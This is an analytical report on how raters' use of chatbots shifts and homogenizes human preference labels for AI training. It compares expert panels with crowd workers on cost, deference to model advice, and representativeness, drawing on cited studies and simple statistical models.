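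The earlier formula for the recorded share also gives the size of the shift. If a share h of unaided raters prefer answer A, and the model recommends A in a share m of cases, then

shift in the recorded share for A = a × d × (m − h)

Suppose 60% of unaided raters prefer A and the model recommends it 80% of the time. If raters consult the model on 10% of labels and adopt its choice half the time, the share of labels favoring A rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 points, from 60% to 61%. If they consult it on 80% of labels and always adopt its choice, the share rises by 16 points, to 76%. A 1-point error hardly matters, but a 16-point error makes a modest majority look like a large one.

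A model's advice can corrupt labels even when the overall shift is zero. The model and the unaided raters might each choose A 60% of the time, but on different pairs. Changes in the two directions would then cancel out in the total, but a reward model would still learn from the altered labels because it trains on individual pairs. If g is the share of pairs on which the rater and the model agree anyway, the share of labels that change is a × d × (1 − g).

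### How often experts and models disagree

The best figures for g on expert preferences are two years old. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of model-written answers to 25 questions in their field. A language model judged the same pairs. On overall preference, it agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, while chance agreement would be about 50%.

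If all of these experts had copied the model, about a third of their labels would have changed. With the milder values from the example (a = 10%, d = 0.5), fewer than 2% would have changed. Some of the original labels in that third are not worth preserving, since experts also disagree with one another and sometimes choose carelessly.

Agreement also varies widely by task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, four standard models matched the experts' consensus on 64% to 69% of items on average, depending on the model. On individual datasets, agreement ranged from 43% to 87%, with both extremes in law.

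Newer figures are higher, but they concern rubrics. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model on 29,511 judgements of whether an answer met one of HealthBench's criteria. The model scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and physicians scored 0.672 against each other, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A model can therefore predict a doctor's verdict on a criterion about as well as another doctor can. This result is little evidence about preferences, because two doctors who agree that both answers mention the kidneys may still differ over which one to give a patient.

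Professionals and models can also differ systematically, which makes m − h large. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an experiment previously run on professional judges. The model reached the legally correct outcome in every case, while the judges had done so in 52%. If a quarter of the judges' recorded decisions had been the model's instead, the share of correct outcomes would have risen by 12 percentage points. A developer who wants the law applied correctly would welcome that shift, but it would make the data worse for one who wants to learn how judges actually decide.

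### How experts respond to right and wrong advice

In dermatology, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured almost directly how much a model's advice changed physicians' answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then read answers from CORA, a system in which a language model searches and cites medical texts, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

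When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48. Excluding cases in which both were wrong, physicians adopted CORA's answer in 127 of 219 disagreements, or about 58%.

The physicians checked the advice, but their checks often misled them. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and took up the answer 75% of the time when they thought at least one did, compared with 25% when they thought none did. When they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The citations may not have caused all of the difference in uptake, since a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

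In a randomized trial in Pakistan, researchers deliberately inserted errors into a model's advice, whereas CORA's errors were its own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained inserted errors. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

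The physicians with flawed advice got the leading diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group, a gap of 18.3 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 37 points lower. Some of that difference reflects the lack of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice, because the comparison group had error-free recommendations and no group worked without advice.

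Experience partly protects experts from a model's bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that radiology residents chose the right next step for 84.0% of breast imaging cases when a model's estimate of cancer risk was sound, and for 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell most among early-stage residents and stayed about the same among advanced ones.

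*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. All of them had medical training, so a credential check for a medical degree would not separate those who resisted wrong suggestions best from those who resisted them least.

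Other studies found that doctors used less of a model's advice than they could have. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized crossover study in which 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases, some with access to GPT-5.4. Access improved the plans, but the physicians left out many of the model's appropriate recommendations. Had they included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model as they used it.

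*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that, in a trial in real clinics, the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not.

Uptake is probably lower in these two studies partly because adopting the model's advice takes more work. A doctor has to write a model's recommendation into the treatment plan, whereas a rater can adopt a model's preference with the same click that would have recorded their own.

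No known trial has given lawyers deliberately wrong advice from a language model. The nearest evidence comes from older software that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, in which judges who relied on such scores gave markedly less jail time. The researchers observed real sentencing and did not assign the advice at random, so the study shows that judges respond to software but does not measure how often they follow its advice.

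### Experts and lay raters on the same task

A comparison in education comes closer to preference labeling. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 Prolific workers to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Everyone judged 20 replies without help and 20 more with each of four kinds of advice from GPT-4. The researchers selected the replies so that the advice was wrong on four of every 20.

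When the model gave a wrong verdict without explanation, the tutors' error rate rose from 51.6% to 66.0%, and the Prolific workers' rose from 53.6% to 75.5%. When the verdict was right, the tutors' error rate fell from 25.1% to 20.6% and the workers' from 22.3% to 13.4%. Dividing the judgements that moved towards the model by those on which the raters would otherwise have disagreed with it gives a rough estimate of uptake:

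| Advice from the model | Tutors | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 22% | 42% |
| Verdict with key words highlighted | 22% | 55% |
| Verdict with written reasoning | 41% | 51% |
| Verdict with highlighting and reasoning | 38% | 64% |

The tutors deferred to the model less than the crowd did under every kind of advice. The gap was smallest when the advice came with a written explanation, as chatbot advice usually does, and the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly in that case. On these figures, tutors could consult a model between 1.2 and 2.5 times as often as the crowd before their labels contained more of the model's choices than the crowd's labels did. That margin matters if professionals turn out to consult models more often.

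This is some of the best evidence for expert panels, but suppliers would prefer evidence that experts are more accurate. The tutors were no more accurate than the Prolific workers without help (69.6% against 71.4% correct) and slightly less accurate with it, because they rejected good advice along with bad. The tutors were also 22 years old on average, so their results may be weak evidence about a cardiologist with decades of practice.

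In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalyzed public data and found a similar pattern among more senior professionals. Misleading advice lowered accuracy by 7.1 points among 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, and by 17.2 points among 244 lay people judging art. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, the dermatology group gave it up about 15% of the time and the art group about 33%. But the dermatology group also accepted only 10% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake, compared with 31% in the art group. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain these differences.

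The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also worked in dermatology, but they accepted 64% of the advice that would have corrected them. Uptake in one specialty can therefore range from about a tenth to well over half. A fluent answer with sources may persuade doctors more than other forms of advice. If so, the chatbot's design matters at least as much as the rater's qualification.

Confidence may matter more than competence in determining how much a model's advice changes a label. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews evidence that experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices follow poor advice too readily. Its experiment defines experts as people who consider themselves knowledgeable, whether or not they hold a credential. If confidence is what makes people less likely to follow advice, a developer could find many such labelers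 among crowdworkers without credentials.

All these figures probably understate uptake among raters who break a ban on using models. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, so they had a view of their own to defend. A tired rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot without reading them has no such view. Uptake is then close to 100%, and a doctor's label is no better protected than a lay person's. Expertise can help only when the rater thinks about the question before seeing the advice, or at least examines the advice.

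### Why assisted raters agree with each other

Raters who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes, and how much this raises their agreement depends on how often they adopt its choice. Let q = a × d be the chance that a label carries the model's choice, t the chance that two unaided raters agree, and s the chance that an unaided rater matches the model. If the model gives everyone the same answer, then

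P(two raters agree) = q² + 2q(1 − q)s + (1 − q)²t

If every pair of answers in the opening example splits unaided raters 60 to 40, two raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and one rater matches the model 56% of the time. With light use of the model (q = 5%), agreement between raters barely changes. With heavy use (q = 80%), it rises to 84%. Judged by agreement, the heavily assisted labels look far better, although four-fifths of them are the model's choice.

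*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows the same effect among crowd workers. Five people read each of 200 quotations from community discussions about health and chose the themes that applied. Without help, a majority of the five gave 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers could see the suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%. All five gave the model's label 8% of the time without help, and up to 38% of the time when the screen highlighted it in advance. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

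One theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 of the 200 quotations to 19 in the assisted labels. A researcher relying on those labels would have reported that data strongly influenced this community's decisions about vaccines.

Shared errors are especially harmful in a small panel, which relies on a few people to correct one another. If five doctors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. If all five instead copy a model that is right 80% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but the majority becomes less accurate because all five make the same errors. Real doctors share textbooks and habits, so their errors are never fully independent, and the loss would be smaller.

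Raters who used different chatbots would make fewer of the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from several companies outperformed teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, which suggests that the mistakes of different companies' models only partly overlap. A developer can't rely on this when raters don't disclose their chatbot use, because it doesn't know which chatbots they consult.

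The developer can, however, look for agreement between raters that the model does not explain. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs neither text nor correct answers, so it can work on clicks. The developer has a popular model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, a rater gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same question and loses one for matching that colleague's answer to a different question. A rater who only copies the model scores about zero, because they give the same answer to every question in a group. A rater who notices things that other people notice and the model misses scores higher.

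The method works best if the developer's model resembles the one the raters use. It is designed to catch raters who copy some answers and think about the rest. It may fail against raters who form a view and then blend it with the model's answer, as a conscientious expert using a chatbot might well do. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on simulated cheats.

### Whether a checked label is still the expert's own

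Many professionals believe that looking at a model's answer does not change their judgement. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany insisted that the doctor remained responsible for the decision. One said they would never simply adopt an answer from AI but wanted to have seen it. Three acknowledged that its output had sometimes come close to influencing them strongly.

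On questions of fact, a label's accuracy matters more than whose judgement it records. There is fairly good evidence that model assistance makes experts more accurate. In the HealthBench comparison, the best answers of 2024 came from physicians editing a model's drafts. By April 2025, newer models matched or outscored the physicians on all five of the benchmark's measures, according to The Decoder.

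HealthBench probably overstates the models' performance somewhat, because physicians don't normally write chat-style replies and the grader, GPT-4.1, was also one of the newer models being compared with them. The scores also don't measure how many of the drafts' mistakes the physicians left uncorrected.

A developer also has to compare the expert-checked answers with the model's own, and the experts do worse in this comparison. CORA alone was right on about 88% of the questions that three physicians rated, while physicians who had read its answers were right on 82.6% of all their questions. In *AI Knows Best?*, the model's advice was right 80% of the time, and the tutors who received it were right 70% to 73% of the time. The assisted physicians in Wu and colleagues' study also scored below the leading models.

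An expert who mostly confirms a model's answers therefore adds little on questions of fact, even if they check honestly. Experts add value when they correctly overrule the model, as CORA's readers did the 31 times they kept a correct answer that CORA had contradicted. A developer could pay for these corrections by asking experts to explain each disagreement and sending the disputed questions to a second expert.

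Some medical projects already separate the model's contribution from the physicians'. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a model drafts a rubric for each consultation, and physicians request changes until they approve it. *ClinAlign* (2026) trains a model on about 7,000 medical questions, using both model-drafted rubrics and versions that physicians have revised. Comparing a draft with the approved version shows what the physicians contributed.

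On questions of preference, which have no correct answer to check against, a model can still help by supplying facts. If its advice to a doctor comparing two replies about back pain is that one omits a warning sign, she can verify this and may reasonably change her mind, and the new preference is hers. But if the advice is only that the other reply is more reassuring, she has nothing to verify, and if she adopts that judgment, the developer records the model's preference as a doctor's.

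In two experiments with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found that people generally considered a legal decision as fair as a purely human one if a person had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Buyers and the public may likewise trust a dataset described as "reviewed by physicians" equally whether the physicians spent ten minutes or ten seconds on each pair.

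A developer that allows assistance can avoid some of this uncertainty by recording each rater's choice before and after they see the model's advice, as Chanda and colleagues did. The first choice records the rater's own preference, and the second may be better evidence about the facts. The difference between them measures how much the advice changed each rater's choice. This works only if raters don't consult a chatbot of their own before making the first choice.

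## What an expert label costs and what the money buys

At common pay rates, an expert label can cost more than 15 times as much as a crowd label. The extra money buys knowledge that crowds lack, but there is little evidence that it buys judgement made without a model's help. If both groups can do the task, a buyer with $1,000 gets a better estimate from the crowd unless models assist with more than about a quarter of the crowd's labels.

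### What raters earn

In November 2025 Mercor closed a project called Musen, which paid contractors $21 an hour to analyze videos from platforms such as Instagram. Mercor then offered them a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, according to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). One contractor who switched found the tasks nearly identical. Mercor told contractors that Nova would bring steadier work, and its head of communications called the claims against the company inaccurate. About 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*.

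Academic researchers pay crowds even less. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences, recruited 106 people on Prolific at $12 an hour. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers earned $0.15 per label, or about $9 an hour at about a minute per label.

Specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports a higher maximum. Most advertised work pays much less. On 5 December 2026, the median of 3,262 advertised rates was $50 an hour, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* on the job board AITraining.jobs.

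| Rater | Hourly rate | Pay for a three-minute label |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers (*The Point of No Return*) | $9 | $0.45 |
| Prolific workers (*Same Words, Different Judgments*) | $12 | $0.60 |
| Mercor contractors on Nova (Ngo) | $16 | $0.80 |
| Mercor contractors on Musen (Ngo) | $21 | $1.05 |
| All AI training work, median advertised (AITraining.jobs) | $50 | $2.50 |
| Specialists (Bianet) | $150 | $7.50 |
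| Civil rights attorneys, highest advertised (EconoTimes) | $400 | $20.00 |

Price is a poor guide to a rater's qualifications. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, lists median advertised rates of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents. Some of that gap may reflect different tasks or seniority. Advertised rates also don't show how many hours of work people get, or whether anyone earns the top figure.

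### The cost of one label

A rater's pay is only part of what a label costs. If w is the hourly wage and m the minutes per label, then

cost per label = wm/60 + S/N + vR

Here S is the cost of screening one rater, N is the number of labels that rater then produces, v is the share of labels that get a second review, and R is the cost of one review.

At $150 an hour, three minutes of an expert's time costs $7.50. Three minutes is a reasonable guess for a careful judgement. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education experts took 2.8 minutes on average to label one thing a tutor had said and explain their choice. Comparing two long medical answers could easily take longer.

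Screening adds little to the cost of each label if the expert stays. Suppose the supplier pays candidates the full rate for a five-hour trial and admits half of them. Screening then costs $1,500 per admitted expert, or $0.50 per label over 3,000 labels. If a second expert spends four minutes reviewing one label in five, that adds $2 per label and brings the total to $10. But if the project ends after 300 labels, screening alone costs $5 per label and the total rises to $14.50. Buyers who start and stop projects at short notice therefore waste much of what they spend on screening.

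Three minutes of a Prolific worker's time at $12 an hour costs $0.60. The platform's fee is extra, as is the supplier's margin on the expert label.

### What $1,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to estimate what share of people prefer answer A to answer B. That buys 100 expert labels at $10 each, or about 1,667 crowd labels at $0.60 each. Assume that 60% of each group truly prefers A, that the experts judge unaided, and that all labels are independent. A share *a* of the crowd labels is model-assisted, and assistance raises the chance that a label favors A by 20 points, to 80%, as it would if raters always copied a chatbot that picks A 80% of the time.

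The estimate can be wrong because assistance shifts it, or because a sample differs by chance from the population. Mean squared error adds the square of the shift to the variance due to chance:

mean squared error = (0.2a)² + 0.24/n

where n is the number of labels and 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4. The square root of this figure gives the typical error. For the 100 unaided experts, it is 4.9 percentage points. For the crowd, it depends on how many of the labels are assisted:

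| Crowd's assistance rate | Crowd's typical error | Experts' typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 1% | 1.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 8% | 2.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 24% | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 35% | 7.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 84% | 16.8 points | 4.9 points |

The two groups' errors are equal when 0.04a² = 0.0024 − 0.000144, or when *a* is about 24%. Below that rate, the crowd's much larger sample more than makes up for the chatbot's influence.

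Prolific is well below the threshold, whether we use the 1% from chat logs or the 8% from Xu and Malkin's survey. Mechanical Turk is far above it, at 83.7%. But none of these figures comes from preference labeling, and the 8% and 83.7% are shares of people whom the researchers flagged mainly for how they answered open-ended questions.

The people Xu and Malkin flagged may not have used a model when they only had to click. The chatbots the researchers tried all passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, but only 67.4% of the flagged participants did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Some probably clicked carelessly. If all the flagged Mechanical Turk workers clicked at random, each of their labels would shift by 10 points towards an even split, and the crowd's typical error would be about 8.5 points. The experts would still do better, but because of the crowd's carelessness rather than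 its use of models.

The 24% threshold also depends on how far assistance moves a label. Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection in which a 4.4% assistance rate inflated a result by 2.3 points. That implies a shift of about 52 points per assisted response, which would lower the threshold to 9%. Prolific's 8% would then barely meet it.

A larger budget makes assistance matter more, because extra labels reduce chance error but not the shift. At the same prices, the threshold falls to 7.5% for a developer with $10,000 and to 2.4% for one with $100,000. The whole budget helps measure general patterns, such as how much people like long answers, because a reward model learns them from many pairs of answers at once, even though nobody would spend $100,000 on a single pair. Large AI companies therefore have more reason to worry about a slightly contaminated crowd than a researcher with a small grant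 does.

At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, a three-minute expert label costs $2.50, so $1,000 would buy 400 labels before screening and review. At that price, the crowd would lose its advantage at an assistance rate of about 11%.

### When the crowd can't judge, or the experts aren't unaided

The comparison assumed that lay raters want the same answer as experts and can recognize it. Suppose instead that raters compare two plans for syndicating a loan, and 60% of specialists prefer plan A, while lay raters judge by the layout and split evenly. The crowd's estimate is then ten points off, and collecting 1,667 labels does not reduce that error. At these prices, a gap of just under five points between lay and expert judgement makes the experts the better buy, even if nobody in the crowd uses a model.

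This is the strongest reason to pay for experts. Assistance could even improve the crowd's estimate here. If a third of the lay raters copied a chatbot that picks plan A 80% of the time, exactly 60% of the crowd would pick it, although that would be luck.

A credential does not guarantee more accurate labels. The trained tutors in *AI Knows Best?* were no more accurate than Prolific workers when both judged praise without help. A developer should therefore test experts and crowd workers on a sample of its own questions before paying experts 17 times as much per label.

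Experts who use models weaken the case for paying more. If e is the experts' assistance rate and assistance moves their labels by the same 20 points, the crowd's estimate is better as long as

a < √(e² + 0.0564)

The threshold rises from 24% to 26% if 10% of expert labels are model-assisted, and to 38% if 30% are. But if experts defer to a model only half as much as the crowd does, as the tutors roughly did when they saw only its verdict, the threshold with 30% assisted is 28%. So on a budget of $1,000, experts' resistance to bad advice offsets much of the harm from their own model use, but their main weakness is still that the budget buys so few labels.

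Even 100 may overstate what the developer gets, because the calculation treated the labels as independent, and labels from the same expert tend to resemble one another.

### Whether higher pay buys unaided work

Suppliers argue that well-paid raters have more to lose by cheating, but nobody seems to have tested this on experts. On Prolific, raters used more model assistance on better-paid tasks, but that may be because those tasks were harder.

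The best test under way is a registered trial by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. They plan to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific, plus comparison groups on other platforms, for a set of tasks that includes data labeling. The trial randomizes four things:

- base pay, which is high or low
- a bonus, which is absent, low or high
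- tools meant to prevent AI use, which are present or absent
- sanctions, which are either absent or combine a moral appeal with a fine.

The researchers will detect AI use from typing, mouse movements, pasted text, tab switching, writing style and self-reports. With about 1,500 people in each group, the trial should detect whether sanctions reduce AI use by around three percentage points from a starting rate of 8%. It won't show whether the appeal or the fine caused any reduction, because participants get both or neither.

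Kuruvila and colleagues also distinguish two effects of pay. Higher pay may attract more bots and careless workers to a study, and it may change how honest workers behave once they join. Credential checks could limit the first effect on an expert panel, so the second matters more there. The registry's May 2026 update still listed the trial as "in development", with an end date of 31 December. No results are known so far, and even a clear result would be about crowd workers, not specialists.

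Evidence on pay structure is less encouraging for suppliers. *薪酬结构对大语言模型采纳及劳动生产率的影响* ("The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption and Labor Productivity"; Han and Yi, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 289 people, mostly students in Beijing, did three tasks. Of these, 208 could use a built-in chatbot for a small fee. Participants on fixed pay used it in 44.8% of tasks. Performance pay raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and a tournament that paid by rank raised it by about 12.

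Paying experts extra for matching gold answers can backfire, because it gives them a reason to consult a chatbot whenever they think it will do better than they would. Han and Yi found the effect of performance pay mainly among participants who expected the chatbot to improve their results. Those participants were allowed to use the chatbot, so they were not cheating.

Of the three tasks, the one most like preference labeling gave participants five minutes to predict which online video in each of 12 pairs had more views. About 26% of participants on fixed pay used the chatbot. The share was only about five percentage points higher with performance pay, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper suggests that participants didn't expect a chatbot to help much with guessing what viewers like. Raters might also expect little help with questions of taste, but more with questions about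 drug interactions.

Penalties can backfire in the same way. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) describes a registered trial to test whether people will pay more for AI access when wrong answers cost them more. If they will, a fine for bad labels would encourage labelers to use a model. A supplier would then do better to fine them for using one, though it would need a way to detect that use.

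Nor do large bonuses reliably improve crowd work, according to *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how studies of human-AI decisions pay their participants.

Who reviews the work may matter as much as the pay. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2024 in which 208 Prolific workers wrote captions for 20 images. They received $8 plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half were told that a graduate student would judge their captions, and half that ChatGPT would. The workers judged by ChatGPT used outside tools nearly twice as often, a difference of 9.7 percentage points. The researchers detected this use mainly from pasted text. Both groups were offered the same bonuses, so money can't explain the gap. Even workers with human judges sometimes pasted in text, although the pay was above Prolific's usual rate.

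Mercor may already have useful data. When thousands of contractors faced a pay cut from $21 to $16 for nearly identical work, the company could have compared their use of model assistance before and after. The people who accepted the lower rate probably differed from those who left, but tracking the same people across both projects would partly correct for that.

A buyer who cares mainly about unaided judgement could also pay for supervised sessions. If these cost $40 an hour per rater, they would add $2 to a three-minute label, bringing the expert label to $12 and the crowd label to $2.60. For $1,000 the buyer could then get 83 supervised expert labels, with a typical error of 5.4 points, or 385 supervised crowd labels, with a typical error of 2.5 points. The crowd could be local recruits without a degree. Where lay people can judge the answers, the supervised crowd is the better purchase.

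### Making a few expert labels go further

Developers who need experts' knowledge but can't afford thousands of their labels use models to extend each judgement. One way is to have an expert write a rubric that a model uses to grade answers. If a physician charges $150 for an hour spent writing a rubric for one question, and the model grades 16 answers with it, each grade costs over $9, about as much as an expert label. If the developer uses the question 50 times in training, with 16 answers each time, the same rubric covers 800 answers at 19 cents each.

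In Almog and colleagues' experiment, paying graduate students to grade the captions cost $6,480, or about $1.56 per caption. Having GPT-4o grade them cost $11.67, or about 0.3 cents per caption. That difference explains the appeal of model judges, but the same experiment suggests that raters may be more inclined to let a model do their work if they know a model will check it.

Thomson Reuters combined scarce expert work with model judges when it built its own AI model for law, tax and journalism. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company directed its experts towards subjects that the existing training data barely covered. It also used other developers' openly available models as judges during development, and may later replace them with its own, which would then help determine what their successors learn. The project cost about $40 million, including staff, computing,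 vendors and the experts' pay, although the final training run of the larger model cost less than $450,000.

Another method sends experts only the cases on which models disagree. He and colleagues tested it on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had drawn up a codebook, a set of written rules for assigning 29 labels to what tutors say, such as when a remark counts as a particular teaching move. Six models from different companies applied an early version to 6,595 remarks. The researchers then scored how much the models disagreed on each one:

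D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

where p is the share of models that chose a given label. The score is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six differ. With only two answers to choose from, as in a preference label, a five-to-one split would score 0.25 and an even split 0.39.

Each expert labeled 60 disputed remarks and wrote down their reasons, without seeing the models' choices. A model then used the 120 labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. When the six models applied the new version to 4,032 other remarks, they matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% using the early codebook and 57.8% using the version that the experts had refined over six months.

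The labeling took each expert 2.8 hours. At $150 an hour, both experts' time would cost about $845, or 21 cents for each of the 4,032 remarks that the models went on to label. The true cost is higher, because the experts drew on what they had learned from months of earlier work on the project.

He and colleagues also tried a cheaper arrangement, in which a model drafted changes to the codebook and the experts approved or edited them. This took each expert less than an hour but barely improved on the early codebook, with accuracy between 52.0% and 53.7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts covered different labels and spent less time on this version. Still, it suggests that buyers get more from experts by asking for their judgement first than by asking them to approve a model's.

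The same approach would save a great deal on preference labels. Expert labels for 10,000 pairs would cost $100,000 at $10 each. If six models agreed on 80% of the pairs, experts would need to judge only the other 2,000, for $20,000, and running the models might cost a couple of hundred dollars. But the buyer would then have arranged for 80% of the finished labels to come from models, more than three times the assistance rate at which the crowd lost its advantage in the $1,000 comparison.

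The buyer at least knows which labels came from models. The danger is that all six models will agree on a label that experts would reject. If all six favor long answers, for example, no expert will see the pairs on which that bias made them agree. The buyer can check for this by sending experts a random sample of the undisputed pairs. Experts could judge 300 of them for $3,000, and if they reversed one label in ten, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points. The check would work only if the experts judged without a model's help.

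## Whose preferences a small expert panel records

A small expert panel narrows preference data because its members are few and resemble one another. This does little harm when a question has a correct answer that the experts know. But a developer who wants to know what the public prefers would learn far more from a larger and more varied group. Experts also disagree often enough that a small panel may not even record its own profession's view.

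### Few people

One person's labels tend to resemble each other. A rater who dislikes long answers will keep picking the shorter one, and the developer learns little from the 300th time. Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, the number of labels from separate, randomly chosen people that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of labels, k is the number from each rater, and ρ measures how alike one rater's labels are, from 0 (no more alike than labels from different people) to 1 (identical).

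Suppose a developer buys 10,000 labels and ρ is 0.1. Twenty experts who give 500 labels each are worth about 196 independent labels, while 500 raters who give 20 each are worth about 3,450. If 60% of people prefer longer answers, the margin of error in estimating that share is about seven points with the experts and less than two with the larger group.

A ρ of 0.1 is not extreme. In this example, it means raters' personal rates of choosing the longer answer have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so it would be normal for one rater to choose it 45% of the time and another 75%. The value of ρ could be much lower for questions on which people differ less, such as whether an answer contains an obvious mistake. At a ρ of 0.01, the 20 experts' labels would be as informative as about 1,670 independent labels.

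Asking the same experts for more labels barely helps. As k grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of raters divided by ρ. For this panel of 20, that limit is 200 independent labels, however many the experts provide.

A small panel can also miss entire groups of people. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including no one from it. A developer would need 59 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. But professionals are not a random sample of the population. If the same group makes up only 2% of a profession, the chance that a panel of 20 from that profession misses it rises to 67%.

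Leaving out a small group hardly changes the average. If a group making up 5% of the population chose answer A 30 percentage points more often than everyone else, its absence would move the overall share by 1.5 percentage points. The harm falls mainly on the group's members, who later get answers that suit other people.

Developers have relied on few raters before. OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI tested whether their preferences applied to other raters by splitting the labelers into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of new labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers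 they had learned from.

A loss of less than three points is encouraging for small panels, but the test provides little evidence about the wider public, because OpenAI had chosen the contractors in every group the same way. Coyne notes that OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The company said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. A panel chosen this way by a developer would record a narrow range of views whatever its size.

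### People of one kind

Raters were unusually well educated even before the industry turned to experts. Among the InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey, 52.6% had an undergraduate degree and another 36.8% had a master's, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Nearly half were aged 25 to 34, and just over half were Southeast Asian. Only 19 people answered, so these percentages are rough.

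An expert panel further narrows the range of people whose preferences are recorded. For *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 lay people on Prolific and 23 licensed therapists. About 59% of the lay group had at least a four-year degree, while every therapist had a professional degree or a doctorate. Women made up 65% of the therapists and 49% of the lay group.

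For GDPval, its test of how well models do professional work, OpenAI looked for experts with a history of promotion and management responsibility. The experts' past employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the US Department of Defense (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). People with such careers presumably earn more than average. Screening can also narrow a panel by country, since a supplier that interviews in English and checks licences against an American register will find it easiest to admit American doctors.

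These differences matter only if they affect which answers people prefer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) is the best-known early evidence, but it is indirect. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked language models questions from US opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models that developers had tuned with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans, and the models reflected the views of people over 65 poorly. Those models are now old, and the comparison could not show that the raters caused the lean, because developers' instructions and other training data could have had the same effect.

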